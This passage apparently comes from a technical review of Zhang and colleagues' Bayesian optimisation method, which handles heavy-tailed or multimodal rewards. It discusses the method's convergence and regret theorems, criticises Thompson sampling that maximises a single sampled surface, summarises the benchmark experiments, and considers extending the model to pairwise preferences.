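Zhang and colleagues prove that the predicted distribution converges to the true one, averaged over the inputs that the learner visits. This result requires a positive, continuous reward density and a finite moment of order slightly above two, which allows Student noise with more than two degrees of freedom. Their regret theorem is stricter and requires a smooth density, a mean reward whose steepness is limited, and tails that shrink at least as fast as exp(−a|y|^g) for some positive a and g. The tail condition excludes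 Student noise.

Under these conditions, they report that average regret goes to zero for Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible reward function from the posterior and picks the input that maximizes it. The guaranteed rate is very slow. With a density smoothness of 1, and accounting for a step that replaces the inputs with a grid, halving the bound takes about 1,000 times as many trials with one input dimension and about 4 × 10^16 times as many with ten. For an ordinary Gaussian process, the theorem gives only an upper bound on total regret proportional to the number of trials. Any method satisfies such a bound when regret per trial is bounded, so the theorem does not prove that the Gaussian process fails.

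The algorithm itself also has a problem, because it maximises one sampled surface rather than the average of all the surfaces. Suppose people rated A and B in the earlier example, and two surfaces came to represent the 60% and 40% groups. The algorithm would keep choosing A about 60% of the time, however much data it had, although B has the higher average rating. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that average regret vanishes. An ordinary Gaussian process could learn the average rating despite the two groups, because least squares does not need Gaussian noise to estimate a mean.

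The experiments were more encouraging. Zhang and colleagues tested their method on three standard optimisation functions with heavy-tailed noise or uneven smoothness, a simulated investment portfolio, and two problems of choosing neural network settings or architectures. It generally had lower regret than ordinary Gaussian process methods, and about the same on simple functions with well-behaved noise. On the portfolio problem, some baselines did better early on, but the new method was ahead after 60 trials. In one 100-trial run on an uneven function, only three surfaces had noticeable weight by the end.

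All these tests used numerical rewards rather than human preferences. Extending the model to comparisons would be difficult because comparing A and B reveals only the probability that A wins, and many different pairs of reward distributions give the same probability. The model would probably need ratings or repeated choices from the same people to learn the shape of those distributions.
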